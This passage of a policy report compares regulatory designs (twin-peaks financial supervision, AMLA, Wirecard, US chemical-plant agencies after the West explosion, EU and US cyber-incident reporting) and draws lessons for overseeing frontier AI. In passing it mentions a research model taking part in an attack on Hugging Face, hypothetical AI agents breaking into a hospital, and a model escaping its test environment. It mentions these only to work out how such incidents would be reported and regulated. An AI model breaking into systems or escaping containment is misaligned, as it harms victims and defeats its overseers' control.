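A comparison within one country avoids some of this difficulty. Conlon and Huan compared 16 listed British firms that came under both the PRA and the FCA in 2013 with 61 similar firms that came under the FCA alone. Their difference-in-differences design subtracts the change in the second group from the change in the first, which removes the effect of events that affected both groups equally. One of their measures of systemic risk was how far a firm's shares fell on the worst 5% of days for the financial sector.

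By this measure, the firms with two regulators became less risky relative to the others. After the split, their shares fell on bad days by about half a percentage point less than would be expected from the change in the other firms' shares. The average fall in both groups before the split was about 1.7%. Most of the other measures also showed a relative decline in risk.

The result is encouraging for twin peaks, but there is good reason for caution. The firms under two regulators were those whose soundness mattered most to the financial system, not a random sample. In 2013 and 2014, the large banks among them were also the firms most affected by new capital rules, annual stress tests and a law to separate high-street banking from investment banking. The effects of these measures are very hard to distinguish from the effect of the split.

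After the split, the measured risk of the firms with two regulators rose by about 5%, while that of the comparison firms rose by more than 130%. The apparent benefit of twin peaks therefore comes from the sharp rise in the comparison group. Those firms had also lost the FSA and moved to a new supervisor focused mainly on conduct. If the reform made their supervision worse, the resulting increase in their risk would appear in the study as a benefit of twin peaks.

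Another reason for having two supervisors is the risk of capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the firms it oversees. A bank that wants lenient treatment should find it harder to win over two supervisors than one. Fraccaroli's *Supervisory Governance, Capture and Non-Performing Loans* compares bad loans in 116 countries from 1970 to 2016 under supervision by the central bank, by a separate agency, or by both. Shared supervision made little or no difference overall, but in countries with a high risk of capture it was associated with significantly fewer bad loans.

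This is evidence for having two bodies watch the same risk, whereas under twin peaks each body watches its own. It also rests on few cases, since only 13% of the countries shared supervision in 2016. The countries that chose to share may have differed in other ways that kept bad loans down. Fraccaroli used perceptions of corruption to measure the risk of capture, but these are only a rough guide to whether banks influence their supervisors. A captured supervisor may also let banks hide their bad loans, so single supervisors in corrupt countries may look better in the data than they are, though this bias probably works against the finding.

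Together, the studies give no good reason to expect that merging or splitting supervisors will by itself make banks much safer. The evidence is stronger for narrower claims about regulatory capture and consistency between sectors.

### Europe's new money-laundering authority

The European Union recently moved the lead role in its work against money laundering in finance from a general authority to a single-purpose one. The European Banking Authority, which mainly writes rules on the soundness of banks, had held that role since 2020. The new Anti-Money Laundering Authority (AMLA) opened in Frankfurt in July 2025 and took over the banking authority's duties in this field at the start of 2026. From 2028 it will directly supervise about 40 of the riskiest financial firms that operate across borders.

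Under the multi-task model, one reason for the change is that laundering rarely bankrupts a bank, so a supervisor that cares mostly about soundness has little reason to look for it. But the banking authority also had a governance problem. In 2019 its staff proposed to find that Estonian and Danish supervisors had broken EU law in their oversight of Danske Bank, whose Estonian branch had handled about €200 billion for foreign customers, much of it suspicious. A board of national supervisors rejected the proposal. At AMLA, a small executive board of independent members will make decisions about individual firms. If AMLA does better, it will be hard to tell whether the cause is its single purpose or its independent board.

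AMLA is also a merger, because it will do some work that national authorities now do separately. Carmassi, Gati and colleagues (2026), in *Integrated supervision as a pillar of European capital markets*, count 52 national financial supervisors in Europe under 16 different arrangements, excluding the supervisors of money laundering. They are economists at the European Central Bank and favour more supervision at EU level. The creation of AMLA shows that one reform can merge supervision across borders while separating it by task. A bank that has combined its fraud and AML teams will then face a European supervisor for their AML work but not their fraud work.

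### Wirecard

Germany's integrated supervisor, BaFin, has covered banks, insurers and securities markets since 2002, though it shares banking supervision with the central bank. In June 2020 the payments company Wirecard collapsed after admitting that €1.9 billion on its books probably did not exist. The *Financial Times* had been publishing evidence of false accounts for well over a year.

BaFin supervised Wirecard's bank, but it had classified the parent company as a technology firm, which put the parent outside banking supervision. A small private panel was initially responsible for checking the parent's accounts, and BaFin asked it to investigate in early 2019. It was unclear who was responsible for supervising the parent's controls against money laundering, though BaFin believed it was a regional government in Bavaria. The false accounts were at the parent, where BaFin had the least power.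 The merger that created BaFin had not removed these gaps in supervision.

BaFin used its powers over the stock market in Wirecard's favour. In February 2019 it banned traders from making new bets against the company's shares for two months, and it later filed a criminal complaint against two of the journalists. Its staff apparently saw a German company under attack from speculators, but they should also have asked whether the speculators were right. This is close to the conflict of stances that Carrigan describes. Germany responded to the failure with more integration, giving BaFin direct power to investigate companies' accounts.

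### An AI regulator with urgent and slow work

A regulator responsible for both the security and the safety of frontier AI, as some current proposals would create, would face a more severe version of the FSA's problem. Security work is urgent and produces countable results, such as breaches contained and weaknesses repaired. Safety work might mean spending six months finding out why a model did not stay within its limits, and if this prevents a disaster, nobody will see that it did. After each security breach, the regulator's head would have good reason to borrow safety staff for security work and little reason to return them.

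The FSA's experience suggests that the regulator should not be free to do this quietly. The law could give the safety staff their own budget and board, much like the sub-boards the FSA considered in 2009. The head could still move people in an emergency, but would have to tell the legislature and return them by a fixed date. People investigating an event like the attack on Hugging Face could still see both the intrusion and the model's behaviour, which is the main advantage of a single regulator.

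The regulator could also make slow work easier to see. Near misses are useful for this because they happen much more often than disasters. If developers report the serious ones, the regulator can publish each quarter the number of cases it has investigated and faults developers have fixed. But the number of closed cases is a poor target by itself, since staff could meet it by investigating carelessly. Outside experts would need to check a sample of the investigations.

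Capture is also a realistic danger, because there are only a few frontier developers and the people who understand their models often work for them or hope to. Fraccaroli's findings give some support for letting a second body, such as a government testing institute, examine the same models and publish its own conclusions.

The Wirecard case shows the risk of defining too narrowly which companies a law covers. BaFin's powers depended on whether a company counted as a financial firm. Similarly, if an AI regulator's powers depended on whether a company sells a model to the public, it would have no authority over a developer that uses a dangerous model only in its own laboratory. For example, OpenAI had no plans to release the research model that took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

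## Accidents and attacks at American chemical plants

An AI developer has to protect one set of computers against both outside intruders and its own models. American chemical plants have a similar problem, because toxic gas can leak from a tank by accident, or an attacker can release it. Congress and the White House made different agencies responsible for accidents and attacks. In April 2013 a fertilizer plant in the town of West, Texas, exploded while storing tons of a chemical that none of the three main federal programmes was checking there.

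### Three programmes for one tank

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), part of the Department of Labor, protects workers. Its 1992 process-safety rule applies to plants that hold more than a set quantity of a listed chemical. These plants must analyse what could go wrong, train staff, maintain equipment and investigate incidents.

The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has a risk-management rule to protect people near chemical plants. Since 1999, plants with listed chemicals have had to estimate how far the worst possible release would spread, list their accidents from the past five years and prepare for an emergency. They send the EPA a plan and update it at least every five years.

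The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) started the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards (CFATS) in 2007. DHS listed 322 chemicals that terrorists might release, steal or sabotage. A company that held a threshold amount of any listed chemical had to report it to DHS through an online form, and DHS then decided whether the site was high-risk. High-risk sites had to write a security plan that met 18 standards, including ones for fences, background checks and computer security.

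Suppose a plant keeps ammonia in a tank near a road. An OSHA inspector would check whether a worn valve could leak and poison workers. An EPA inspector would check the company's estimate of how many houses the gas could reach, and a DHS inspector would check whether an intruder could climb the fence and open the valve. All three inspectors need to know what is in the tank.

### The explosion at West

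The fullest account of the disaster is *West Fertilizer Company Fire and Explosion* (2016), by the Chemical Safety Board, a federal body that investigates chemical accidents and makes recommendations. The plant blew up on the evening of 17 April 2013, about 20 minutes after the first emergency call about a fire. The blast killed 12 emergency responders and three members of the public, injured more than 260 people and damaged more than 150 buildings outside the plant, including three schools and a nursing home.

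The company kept 40 to 60 tons of ammonium nitrate in plywood bins in a wooden building without sprinklers. This common fertilizer can explode in a fire, especially if soot or other material contaminates it. About 30 tons detonated, and the blast also damaged tanks that held 17 tons of ammonia. The board warned that a stronger blast could have released the gas over the town.

The plant's employees understood security better than safety. They generally knew they had to check that buyers of ammonium nitrate were registered and would use it for farming, but some did not know that it could explode. Many said they knew only because of the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing.

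For years it was unclear whether West was an accident or an attack. The federal explosives bureau, ATF, and the state fire marshal controlled the site as a crime scene for about four weeks, which delayed the board's interviews and chemical tests. In January 2016, faulty wiring, a short circuit in a golf cart and arson were all still possible causes. That May, ATF announced that somebody had set the fire deliberately. Whatever the cause, the storage conditions turned the fire into a disaster, and sprinklers and concrete bins would have helped. Investigators of AI incidents should find it easier to work in parallel, because each agency can have its own copy of the logs.

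### Who knew about the ammonium nitrate

| Body | What it knew | Why it did not know or do more |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OSHA | It had last inspected the plant in 1985 | Its process-safety rule did not list ammonium nitrate |
| EPA | It had the company's plans for ammonia | Its risk-management rule did not list ammonium nitrate |
| DHS | Nothing until the explosion | The company never filed the form |
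| State health department, county planning committee and local fire department | The company's chemical inventory for 2012 listed the ammonium nitrate | Earlier inventories listed only ammonia, and local plans ignored the plant |

The clearest failure to share information concerns DHS. The company's 2012 inventory, which Texas officials had, showed that it held up to 60 times the 2,000 pounds that triggered the duty to report to DHS. Companies must file these inventories by the following 1 March, so a copy would have given DHS about seven weeks to act. DHS could also have noticed the plant much earlier by comparing its records with the EPA's, which went back to 1999, and asking why a fertilizer dealer had never filed with DHS. The Chemical Safety Board thinks a DHS visit might have revealed the dangerous storage. That is plausible, though DHS inspectors would have looked mainly at security.

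Better sharing would have helped OSHA and the EPA less, because their main rules did not cover ammonium nitrate. OSHA chose reactive chemicals with the two highest danger ratings, 3 and 4, for its list, but left out ammonium nitrate, which is rated 3. OSHA considered adding it in the late 1990s but gave up because of "resource constraints and other priorities".

OSHA's process-safety rule did not cover even the plant's ammonia, although the plant held more than three times the threshold quantity. OSHA exempted retailers, which it defined as businesses that earned over half their income from sales to end users, and the company qualified because it sold mainly to farmers. If Küsters is right that the EU's AI Act exempts testing before a product reaches the market, European AI law has a similar gap.

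OSHA did have a 1971 rule on storing ammonium nitrate, but few people in the fertilizer industry knew that it applied to them, and OSHA rarely enforced it. The board found only 19 earlier inspections that led to citations under the rule, nine of them at businesses connected with farm supplies, and none between 1999 and the explosion. The rule was also weak. It allowed wooden bins if they were treated to keep the chemical from soaking in, and it required sprinklers only for more than 2,500 tons of bagged ammonium nitrate. After the explosion, OSHA found nine serious violations of the rule, but the board concluded that the disaster might have happened even with treated bins, since treated wood still burns.

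The local authorities did not use the information they had. The fire department received the 2012 inventory but had not planned for a fire at the plant, and it probably did not know that the fertilizer could detonate. County planners wrongly believed that an exemption for fertilizer retailers covered everything the company stored, so they left the plant out of their emergency plan. Nobody ordered an immediate evacuation.

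A single agency with one form might have learned of the ammonium nitrate years earlier, but it would still have needed an adequate storage rule and firefighters who understood the danger. The company usually corrected faults that inspectors pointed out. After the EPA cited it in 2006 for failing to renew its plan, it hired its insurer to write a proper one. One visit by an inspector from any agency who recognised the danger might therefore have done a lot to reduce it.

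### An order to coordinate

President Obama responded on 1 August 2013 with *Executive Order 13650* (White House, 2013), which covered both safety and security risks. It left every agency in place and created a working group under the heads of DHS, the EPA and the Department of Labor. The group had to improve coordination, share information and propose better rules. The deadlines were short, with 45 days for a pilot of joint working and 90 days for a study of whether ATF could share data on explosives storage, according to the specialist blog Chemical Facility Security News (2013).

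The agencies quickly did what they could do on their own. They published joint advice on storing ammonium nitrate within the month and an action plan the next year. In 2014 the EPA held 32 workshops for local emergency planners in Texas and four nearby states, with 1,340 people attending, and OSHA explained to its inspectors how to apply the 1971 rule.

Binding changes were harder to make. In July 2015 OSHA narrowed the retail exemption from its process-safety rule, a change that would have brought more than 3,800 dealers under the rule because of their ammonia. A federal appeals court struck the change down the next year because OSHA had not consulted the public first. When the Chemical Safety Board reported in January 2016, almost three years after the explosion, ammonium nitrate was still not on OSHA's list or the EPA's, and the board recommended adding it to both.

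### Whether coordination can replace merger

The law professors Jody Freeman and Jim Rossi had defended this kind of coordination in *Agency Coordination in Shared Regulatory Space* (2012). They argue that Congress will keep giving agencies overlapping duties and that merging the agencies will not solve the problems this causes. Agencies can instead consult one another, sign formal agreements about who does what, or write joint rules, and the president can push them to do so. Freeman and Rossi think this reduces duplicated work and contradictory demands while keeping the advantages of several expert bodies.

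One part of the chemical case supports them well. In 1990 Congress told OSHA to write its process-safety rule in coordination with the EPA, and told the EPA to write its own accident rule. The EPA's strictest requirements for preventing accidents are now almost the same as OSHA's, so a plant under both can do most of that work once. Despite the coordination, both agencies left ammonium nitrate out of their rules.

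Separate federal programmes for chemical safety and security created duplicate work at some sites and left gaps at others. The Government Accountability Office's *Chemical Security* (2021) compared the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards (CFATS) programme with eight others. All eight had requirements or guidance similar to at least half of the 18 CFATS standards, and at least 550 of the 3,300 facilities under CFATS also came under another programme. The law excluded more than 1,600 water and wastewater plants from CFATS, and the programmes that covered those plants had no equivalent of four CFATS standards.

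GAO could say only "at least 550" because it had to match names and addresses by computer. More than seven years after the order, the agencies had still not identified the facilities they had in common. A GAO official told Federal News Network that CFATS officials rejected a security plan one company had prepared for the Department of Transportation, and that the company had to write another that said the same thing. After the study, DHS drew up a list of shared facilities and the EPA set up a joint procedure in January 2022, according to GAO.

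These counts are not a strong argument for merger either. Four of the nine programmes were already inside DHS, and they still overlapped. The study also left out OSHA's rules, so it cannot show how much work a merger of all three main programmes would save. A merged agency might also have put visible anti-terrorism work ahead of slow safety work, as the multi-task model predicts.

Freeman and Rossi's approach seems to work best when a law requires agencies to produce something specific, such as matching rules by a certain date. When agencies had a general order to share information, they quickly produced advice and meetings, but not the simple list of shared sites that would have made sharing possible. If several agencies oversee AI developers, the law could require them to keep a common register of developers and models, with an optional single entry point for reports.

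### The security programme lapses

OSHA's and the EPA's rules rest on permanent laws, but Congress had to renew CFATS every few years. In July 2023 the House of Representatives voted 409 to 1 to renew it. Senator Rand Paul then blocked quick passage in the Senate (Axios, *So long CFATS for now*, 2023), and the programme's authority ran out on 28 July. Murray, the official in charge, said in *Resilience in a Time of Uncertainty* that the United States had no regulatory programme for chemical security for the first time in 15 years.

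Congress had still not restored it when GAO published another report with the main title *Chemical Security* in September 2026. CISA, the part of DHS that ran the programme, can no longer make companies report their chemicals, identify the high-risk sites or inspect them. It had been checking about 500,000 people with access to dangerous chemicals against the government's terrorist watchlist, for about $500,000 a year, and had found 13 people on the list. Companies cannot see the list, so they cannot do the checks themselves. GAO recommended that CISA offer voluntary checks, but DHS rejected this, citing legal and practical difficulties.

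CISA offers companies free advice, but its active chemical security staff fell from 214 to 52 between the end of fiscal 2024 and the end of fiscal 2025, and it has cut most of its site visits. Nobody knows how much less secure the plants have become, because CISA has not assessed the effect of the lapse and no longer keeps its old inspection data in a form that GAO could use.

The EPA's rule can replace only part of what CFATS did. It has some requirements or guidance resembling 13 of CFATS's 18 standards, but none on background checks or computer sabotage.

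Keeping the programmes separate limited the damage when CFATS expired, because the rules on accidents stayed in force. If one law with one expiry date had covered all three programmes, a single senator could also have held up protection for workers and neighbours. A merged programme might have had more defenders, but the 409 to 1 vote suggests that CFATS did not lack support. Legislators who want AI security rules to last should probably worry more about expiry dates than about the number of agencies.

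### Publishing dangers without helping attackers

Safety often depends on telling people about a danger, which can conflict with the secrecy that security often requires. Since 1986, US law has let the public see inventories of the hazardous chemicals that many plants store. A parent in West, Texas, could have used one to ask why a school stood so close to tons of ammonium nitrate, but a bomb-maker could have used it to choose a plant to rob.

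The law deals with this by letting an owner keep a chemical's exact location on the site from the public, while requiring the owner to give it to the fire department on request. Secrecy can still go too far. Occupational Health & Safety's *Responders Need More Data on CFATS Facilities* (2018) describes an earlier GAO audit that found first responders might lack information they needed to deal safely with incidents at CFATS sites. GAO recommended giving them better access to the information DHS had collected.

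Publishing evaluation results poses a similar problem for AI developers. Suppose a developer finds that its model can help a beginner through a difficult step in making a toxin. If it publishes the full test, other developers can check their models for the same ability and health officials can prepare. But criminals would also learn which model to use and perhaps which questions to ask. The developer could instead publish the general finding and its severity, and give the exact prompts and answers only to officials and the few outside experts who need them.

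A chemical company loses little by revealing which shed holds its fertilizer, so the law can reasonably let the company decide whether to withhold that location. An AI developer may want to hide a bad result to avoid embarrassment, so it should need a regulator's approval to withhold information.

The right amount of secrecy also depends on the kind of risk. An account of how a model escaped a test environment will usually help other developers more than criminals once the developer has repaired the environment. Working instructions for misusing a model, however, remain dangerous for as long as people can use that model. A merged AI regime that applied one confidentiality rule to both would either hide useful safety lessons or publish instructions for misuse.

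## Cyber-incident reporting: one filing for many authorities

Companies that suffer cyberattacks must report the same attack separately to many authorities. The United States and the European Union have both tried to merge these reports into one filing while leaving every authority in place. Neither scheme was running in late 2026, so most of the evidence is counts and forecasts.

### Forty-five American rules

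In 2022 Congress passed the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA), which created a council of federal agencies, led by DHS, to look for overlaps among existing reporting rules. The council found 45 rules in force at 22 agencies and expected seven more, according to IT Brew's *Cyber incident reporting requirements are way too complex federal report finds* (2023). DHS published the findings on 19 September 2023 (Wiley, *DHS Calls for Critical Harmonization of Cyber Incident Reporting*, 2023).

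TechTarget reported that the rules differed in their definitions, deadlines, contents and filing methods. For example, a publicly traded bank has 36 hours to tell its banking regulator about a serious incident and four business days to tell investors, but the four days start only when the bank decides the incident is material. The first report is confidential and the second is public, so one form could hardly serve for both.

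DHS recommended a standard definition of a "reportable cyber incident" and a common form, according to Federal News Network. It also proposed that companies file a first report within 72 hours of reasonably believing that such an incident has happened. Leaders of 33 departments and agencies contributed to the DHS report (Simon, Ridgway and colleagues, 2023, *Federal Report Proposes Harmonization of Divergent Cyber Incident Reporting Regimes*), but its proposals were not binding. DHS asked agencies to adopt the definition "wherever practicable" and let them adapt it to their own industries.

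### CIRCIA's unfinished rule

CIRCIA will also require companies in critical infrastructure, such as power suppliers and hospitals, to report serious incidents to CISA within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24 hours of making them. This new duty begins only when a final rule takes effect, which CISA has repeatedly delayed. CISA published a proposed rule in April 2024 and missed the legal deadline of October 2025 for the final one. In July 2026 it was aiming for September, according to Nextgov's *CISA expects to finalize key cyber reporting rule by September* (2026).

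The final rule went to the White House for review on 1 October. It was still there on 10 November, according to *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026). More than four years after Congress passed the law, only federal civilian agencies have to report incidents to CISA.

By itself, CIRCIA adds another reporting requirement. Congress tried to prevent this by exempting companies that already have to send substantially similar information to another federal agency within a similar time. The exemption applies only if that agency has agreed to pass the reports to CISA. Companies would then avoid a second filing without needing a shared portal, but CISA has to negotiate an agreement with each agency. GAO's *Critical Infrastructure Protection* found that DHS was having difficulty harmonising the rules and finding an efficient way for agencies to share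 reports.

Nobody outside the government knows how much duplication will remain. Many companies asked CISA for a narrower rule that fit better with other reporting duties. Wiley's *Last Call for Public Comment on DHS Cyber Incident Reporting Rules* said in October 2026 that the rule's text was not public and it was unclear how much CISA had changed it.

### Europe's single entry point

The European Commission proposed a more direct solution on 19 November 2025 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU laws on data and technology. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, would build and run one portal, the single entry point, where companies would file the reports that five laws require.

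| Law | Who reports | What they report |
| --- | --- | --- |
| NIS2 Directive | Providers of important services, such as energy and health care | Cyber incidents that significantly affect the service |
| General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) | Organisations that control personal data | Breaches of that data |
| Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) | Banks and other financial firms | Major IT incidents |
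| Critical Entities Resilience Directive (CER) | Operators that governments have named as critical | Significant disruption of essential services, such as by flood or sabotage |
| eIDAS Regulation | Providers of electronic signatures and similar services | Security breaches |

The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) would let a company use a single notification to meet its duties under several of these laws, an approach the Commission calls "report once, share many". The company could also retrieve an earlier filing and add to it as it learned more. The Commission wants to add reporting rules for electricity networks and aviation later.

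The portal would send each report to the authorities that receive it now. The Commission told national governments that these authorities and their powers would not change, in slides in the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII* (2025). Under NIS2, the events that trigger a report, its contents and its deadlines would also stay the same, according to *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package* by the law firm Kennedys.

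The proposal does change the GDPR's reporting duty. Currently, an organisation must report a personal data breach to the data-protection authority within 72 hours, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. Under the proposal, it would have to report only breaches likely to cause a high risk, and would have 96 hours to do so. The higher threshold would reduce the number of reports even if ENISA never built the portal.

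The European Parliament assigned the proposal jointly to its industry and civil liberties committees. The European Economic and Social Committee, an advisory body, adopted its opinion on 18 March 2026, according to the European Parliament's *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal*. At that point the proposal still needed approval from Parliament and the national governments. Companies would have to use the portal 18 months after the law enters into force, or 24 months if the Commission finds that the portal is not yet reliable or secure. Even if lawmakers adopted the proposal at the end of 2026, the portal would not be compulsory until about mid-2028.

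### A hospital counts its filings

Suppose a hospital discovers at 8 a.m. on a Monday that attackers have disabled its appointment system and copied 40,000 patient records. The hospital must report the attack to the national cybersecurity team under NIS2 because it affects an essential service, and to the data-protection authority under the GDPR because it affects personal data.

NIS2 requires an early warning by 8 a.m. on Tuesday, a fuller notice by Thursday and a final report within a month of that notice. The GDPR report is also due by Thursday. The four filings go through two channels.

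The two laws list 13 items of information for these filings. NIS2 lists two for the early warning, three for the fuller notice and four for the final report, and the GDPR lists four. Two of the NIS2 items largely overlap with two of the GDPR items, because both laws require the hospital to describe what happened and what it is doing about it.

| | Today | With the single entry point |
| --- | --- | --- |
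| Authorities that receive a report | 2 | 2 |
| Filing channels | 2 | 1 |
| Submissions | 4 | 3, if the hospital files for both laws on Thursday |
| Different deadlines | 3 (24 hours, 72 hours, one month) | 4 (24 hours, 72 hours, 96 hours, one month) |
| Items the laws require | 13 | 13, though the hospital might have to write only 11 |

The hospital therefore saves one submission and some typing, but it has more deadlines to meet, because the GDPR deadline moves to Friday while the NIS2 deadline stays on Thursday. It can file for both on Thursday, but then it gains nothing from the longer GDPR deadline.

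The number of fields to fill in is harder to predict because national forms divide the 13 items differently. The Commission would be able to write common templates, drawing on those financial firms already use. A good template could save the hospital more time than the portal would.

The savings should be larger for a group with a hospital in each of three countries. If each hospital were a separate company and the attack hit all three, they would today make 12 submissions to six authorities. It is unclear how much of this work the portal would remove. Slaughter and May's *EU proposes single entry point for cyber incident reporting* notes that the details of how the portal will work are still general.

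The hospital would still have to tell the patients, since leaked medical records are likely to put them at high risk, and it would probably call the police and its insurer. The portal doesn't cover any of these notifications.

### What the savings estimate assumes

The Commission expects the portal to save companies about €41.5 million a year. It calculated this by assuming that the portal would halve the reporting costs of 160,000 organisations under NIS2. This implies that reporting now costs about €83 million a year, or €519 per organisation, so the average organisation would save about €260 a year.

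The Commission calls this estimate conservative and expects the portal could cut reporting by up to 80%. The estimate does leave out organisations that report only under the other four laws. But the 50% figure is an assumption, because nobody has yet measured the portal's effect on companies that use it. The hospital's submissions fell by a quarter, and an organisation that files under only one law would save very little.

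The Commission also cites a study by the European Cyber Security Organisation, an industry association, in which 82% of the organisations surveyed had to notify more than one authority about an incident, and about a fifth had to notify five. This is decent evidence that duplication is common, though organisations with heavier reporting burdens may have been more likely to respond.

The European Parliament's *Simplification of the digital legislative framework* gives at least €1 billion a year as the possible saving from the whole proposal, which also changes the rules on cookies, data sharing and much else. The portal accounts for only about 4% of that amount.

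The €41.5 million is small by comparison, but the Commission's better argument is that reporting takes up staff time during an attack. The people who know enough to write the reports are often also the ones trying to restore the hospital's systems, so an hour of their time on Monday afternoon may be worth far more than their wages.

### Supporters and critics

Data-protection authorities mostly support the proposal, even though it would send them fewer reports. In a joint opinion issued in February 2026, the European Data Protection Supervisor and the board of national data-protection authorities favoured both the higher threshold and the longer deadline (EDPS, 2026). They also strongly supported the portal because it would reduce paperwork without reducing people's protection (Abreu Advogados, *Digital Omnibus Proposal*, 2026). Their main reservation about the portal concerned the security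 of the reports sent through it (Hayes Solicitors, *EDPB and EDPS Back Digital Omnibus Simplification*).

The authorities support the higher threshold, which suggests that they already receive many reports they do not need. A portal that makes filing easier could encourage defensive filing and increase the number of unneeded reports, so it makes sense to raise the threshold at the same time.

The clearest objection comes from CENTR, an association of the registries that run national internet domains such as .de and .fr. It accepts that a single entry point can be useful but opposes one for the whole EU. Most supervision depends on where a company is established, so a registry that works in one country gains little from a European portal. CENTR thinks the portal would mainly benefit a small number of companies, usually from outside the EU. It also fears that the portal would weaken operators'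 relationships with their national authorities and make reporting less resilient.

The worry about resilience is reasonable, because a large attack could disable the portal when thousands of companies needed it. The proposal would require authorities to maintain and publish another way of receiving reports, which should help if companies know about it and have practised using it. ENISA would also have to take existing national portals into account, which might preserve some of the relationships that CENTR values.

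### Different thresholds behind one portal

Before filing anything, the hospital has to decide whether each law applies. If the attackers had disabled the appointment system for a day but copied no data, the hospital would probably have to report under NIS2 but not under the GDPR. If they had copied the patient records without disrupting any service, the GDPR would certainly apply, but the hospital's lawyers might need hours to decide whether NIS2 did too.

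The portal could ask a few questions and suggest which laws apply, but the hospital would still be responsible for the answer. If working out which laws apply costs more than filling in the forms, the Commission's assumption of a 50% saving is too optimistic. A common definition would save more, but lawmakers would have to agree on whether to protect the service or the patients' privacy first. The American council avoided this problem by letting each agency adapt its model definition.

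One filing can also lead to several sets of questions. The cybersecurity team might ask which software the attackers exploited, while the data-protection authority might ask whose records they took. The proposal doesn't put one authority in charge of dealing with the hospital, so five authorities that receive the same report could all contact it at once.

### Little to read after 24 hours

The early warning under NIS2 requires very little information. The hospital has to indicate, where applicable, whether it suspects a malicious act and whether the incident could affect other countries. After 24 hours it may only be able to guess at either answer, and it may not yet know that the attackers copied data.

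The cybersecurity team can still use an early warning to learn whom to call, and three similar warnings from different hospitals on the same morning suggest a wider attack. An early warning is much less useful for deciding which specialists should handle the case, so a portal that permanently routed a report based on its first version would often send it to the wrong office. The hospital could add the GDPR authority when it discovered the stolen records, but only if the portal made this easy.

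### A store of secrets

An incident report may describe the defences that failed and a weakness the company has not yet repaired. An attacker who broke into a shared portal might find reports from all 27 member states, rather than the reports from one country that a national authority would hold.

This danger is realistic. In January 2024 an intruder broke into the online system where CISA kept chemical plants' security plans and assessments of their own weaknesses. CISA found no evidence that the intruder had taken the data, but it warned the companies that the intruder might have seen it.

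The EU proposal limits one part of the risk by barring ENISA from reading the reports unless one of the underlying laws allows it. ENISA would mostly just forward them. But companies would be able to retrieve their old reports, so the portal would have to store them, even if encrypted. Deleting each report from the portal soon after delivery would reduce the risk further, though it would be less convenient.

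If ENISA cannot read the reports, it cannot look for patterns across them the way FinCEN does with suspicious activity reports. CISA also hopes to use its reports this way, and on 9 November 2026 it introduced a more detailed form that should help it connect attacks that look unrelated. If a gang attacked a hospital, a bank and an airport through the same software, ENISA would carry all three reports but might not be allowed to look for the connection. The authorities would have to compare the reports themselves. The portal is meant to support such exchanges, but member states would decide whether to use that feature.

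### What AI incident reporting could borrow

The AI Act is not one of the five laws, so its duties to report serious incidents remain outside the portal. The Commission dealt with the Act in a separate proposal. The telecoms company Telefónica noted in *Regulatory Simplification* that AI incident reporting was "not yet included". In *Digital omnibus a first step and what must come next now* (2026), the technology industry association DIGITALEUROPE said lawmakers should add it.

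Adding AI Act reporting to the portal later should be fairly easy. Under the proposal, any EU law can require companies to use the portal, so lawmakers could amend the AI Act without redesigning the system. ENISA would have to test the new connection first.

Until then, one event could produce reports that nobody connects. Suppose an AI developer's agents, rather than criminals, broke into the hospital. The hospital would report the attack through the portal to its national authorities, and the developer might report it separately to the AI Office in Brussels. The hospital might not know who the intruder was, and the developer might not know whose computer its agents had entered. A common case number would help officials link the two reports, but someone would first have to realise that they concerned the same event.

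Letting developers add to a report later would be especially useful for AI incidents, because they could file before classifying the event. An early warning could require the developer to state whether the agent is still running and which outside systems it has reached. The developer can often provide this information within 24 hours, and a victim needs it quickly. Under such a rule, OpenAI could not have waited a month before reporting the Medicare breach.

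NIS2 also lets companies report near misses voluntarily, and the single entry point would accept these reports. AI developers could use a similar option, but a more convenient channel would not remove their fear of being punished for what they disclose.

The forms would need more work than the portal. CISA's new form has fields for whether an incident involved malware, social engineering (tricking people), hacking techniques or an insider, and it uses MITRE ATT&CK, a standard vocabulary for describing what an adversary does. The hospital could use it to describe a break-in by agents, but the developer that submitted the unwanted US visa forms would have no obvious place to explain that there was no adversary and that the website had worked normally.

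Paperwork savings would matter much less for AI, because only a few frontier developers deal with the AI Office, compared with 160,000 organisations under NIS2 in Europe, and each developer can afford lawyers. At the Commission's average saving of €260 each, ten developers would save a total of €2,600 a year. The reason to build a shared channel for them would be to get warnings to the right people sooner.

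A store of AI incident reports would also attract attackers, since it might contain working jailbreaks or instructions for escaping a developer's test environment. To reduce this risk, the shared portal could hold only the developer's name, the time and a short description, and the developer could send the dangerous details directly to the specialists who need them.

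## Reporting dangerous users: OpenAI and the Tumbler Ridge shooting

Reports of cyberattacks mostly describe damage to computer systems, but when an AI developer reports misuse to the police, it usually reports a person, who may have committed no crime. In the best-known case, OpenAI did not report a ChatGPT user who later killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in northern British Columbia.

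### The banned account

In June 2025, OpenAI's systems flagged a ChatGPT account for content about gun violence. Staff reviewed and banned the account but did not tell the police. The user opened a second account and kept using ChatGPT. On 10 February 2026, the user, who was 18, killed her mother and younger brother at home. She then killed five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school before shooting herself, according to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026).

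OpenAI has software meant to catch banned users who return, but the company says it found the second account only after the shooter's name became public, according to CIVICUS's *AI GOVERNANCE* (2026), an interview with Harvard research fellow Caio Machado. That spring OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote to the town that he was "deeply sorry" the company had not alerted the police about the banned account.

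### The dispute over the decision

Both sides agree that OpenAI banned the account and did not call the police, but they dispute how it made that decision. Victims and their families allege that safety staff recommended telling the police and that company leaders overruled them. OpenAI says the conversations justified a ban but fell short of its higher threshold for a police referral. *오픈AI의 총기폭력 계정 정지, 신고는 안 했는데⋯* (정, 2026), a column by a South Korean lawyer, reports that OpenAI also denies that particular executives took part in the decision. OpenAI has since revised its criteria and says it would report the same activity today.

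No court has yet decided who is right. The column points out that nobody has proved how specific the conversations were, who made the decision or whether a report would have prevented the attack. Eight months passed between the ban and the shooting, so it is unclear how much difference a police visit in June would have made.

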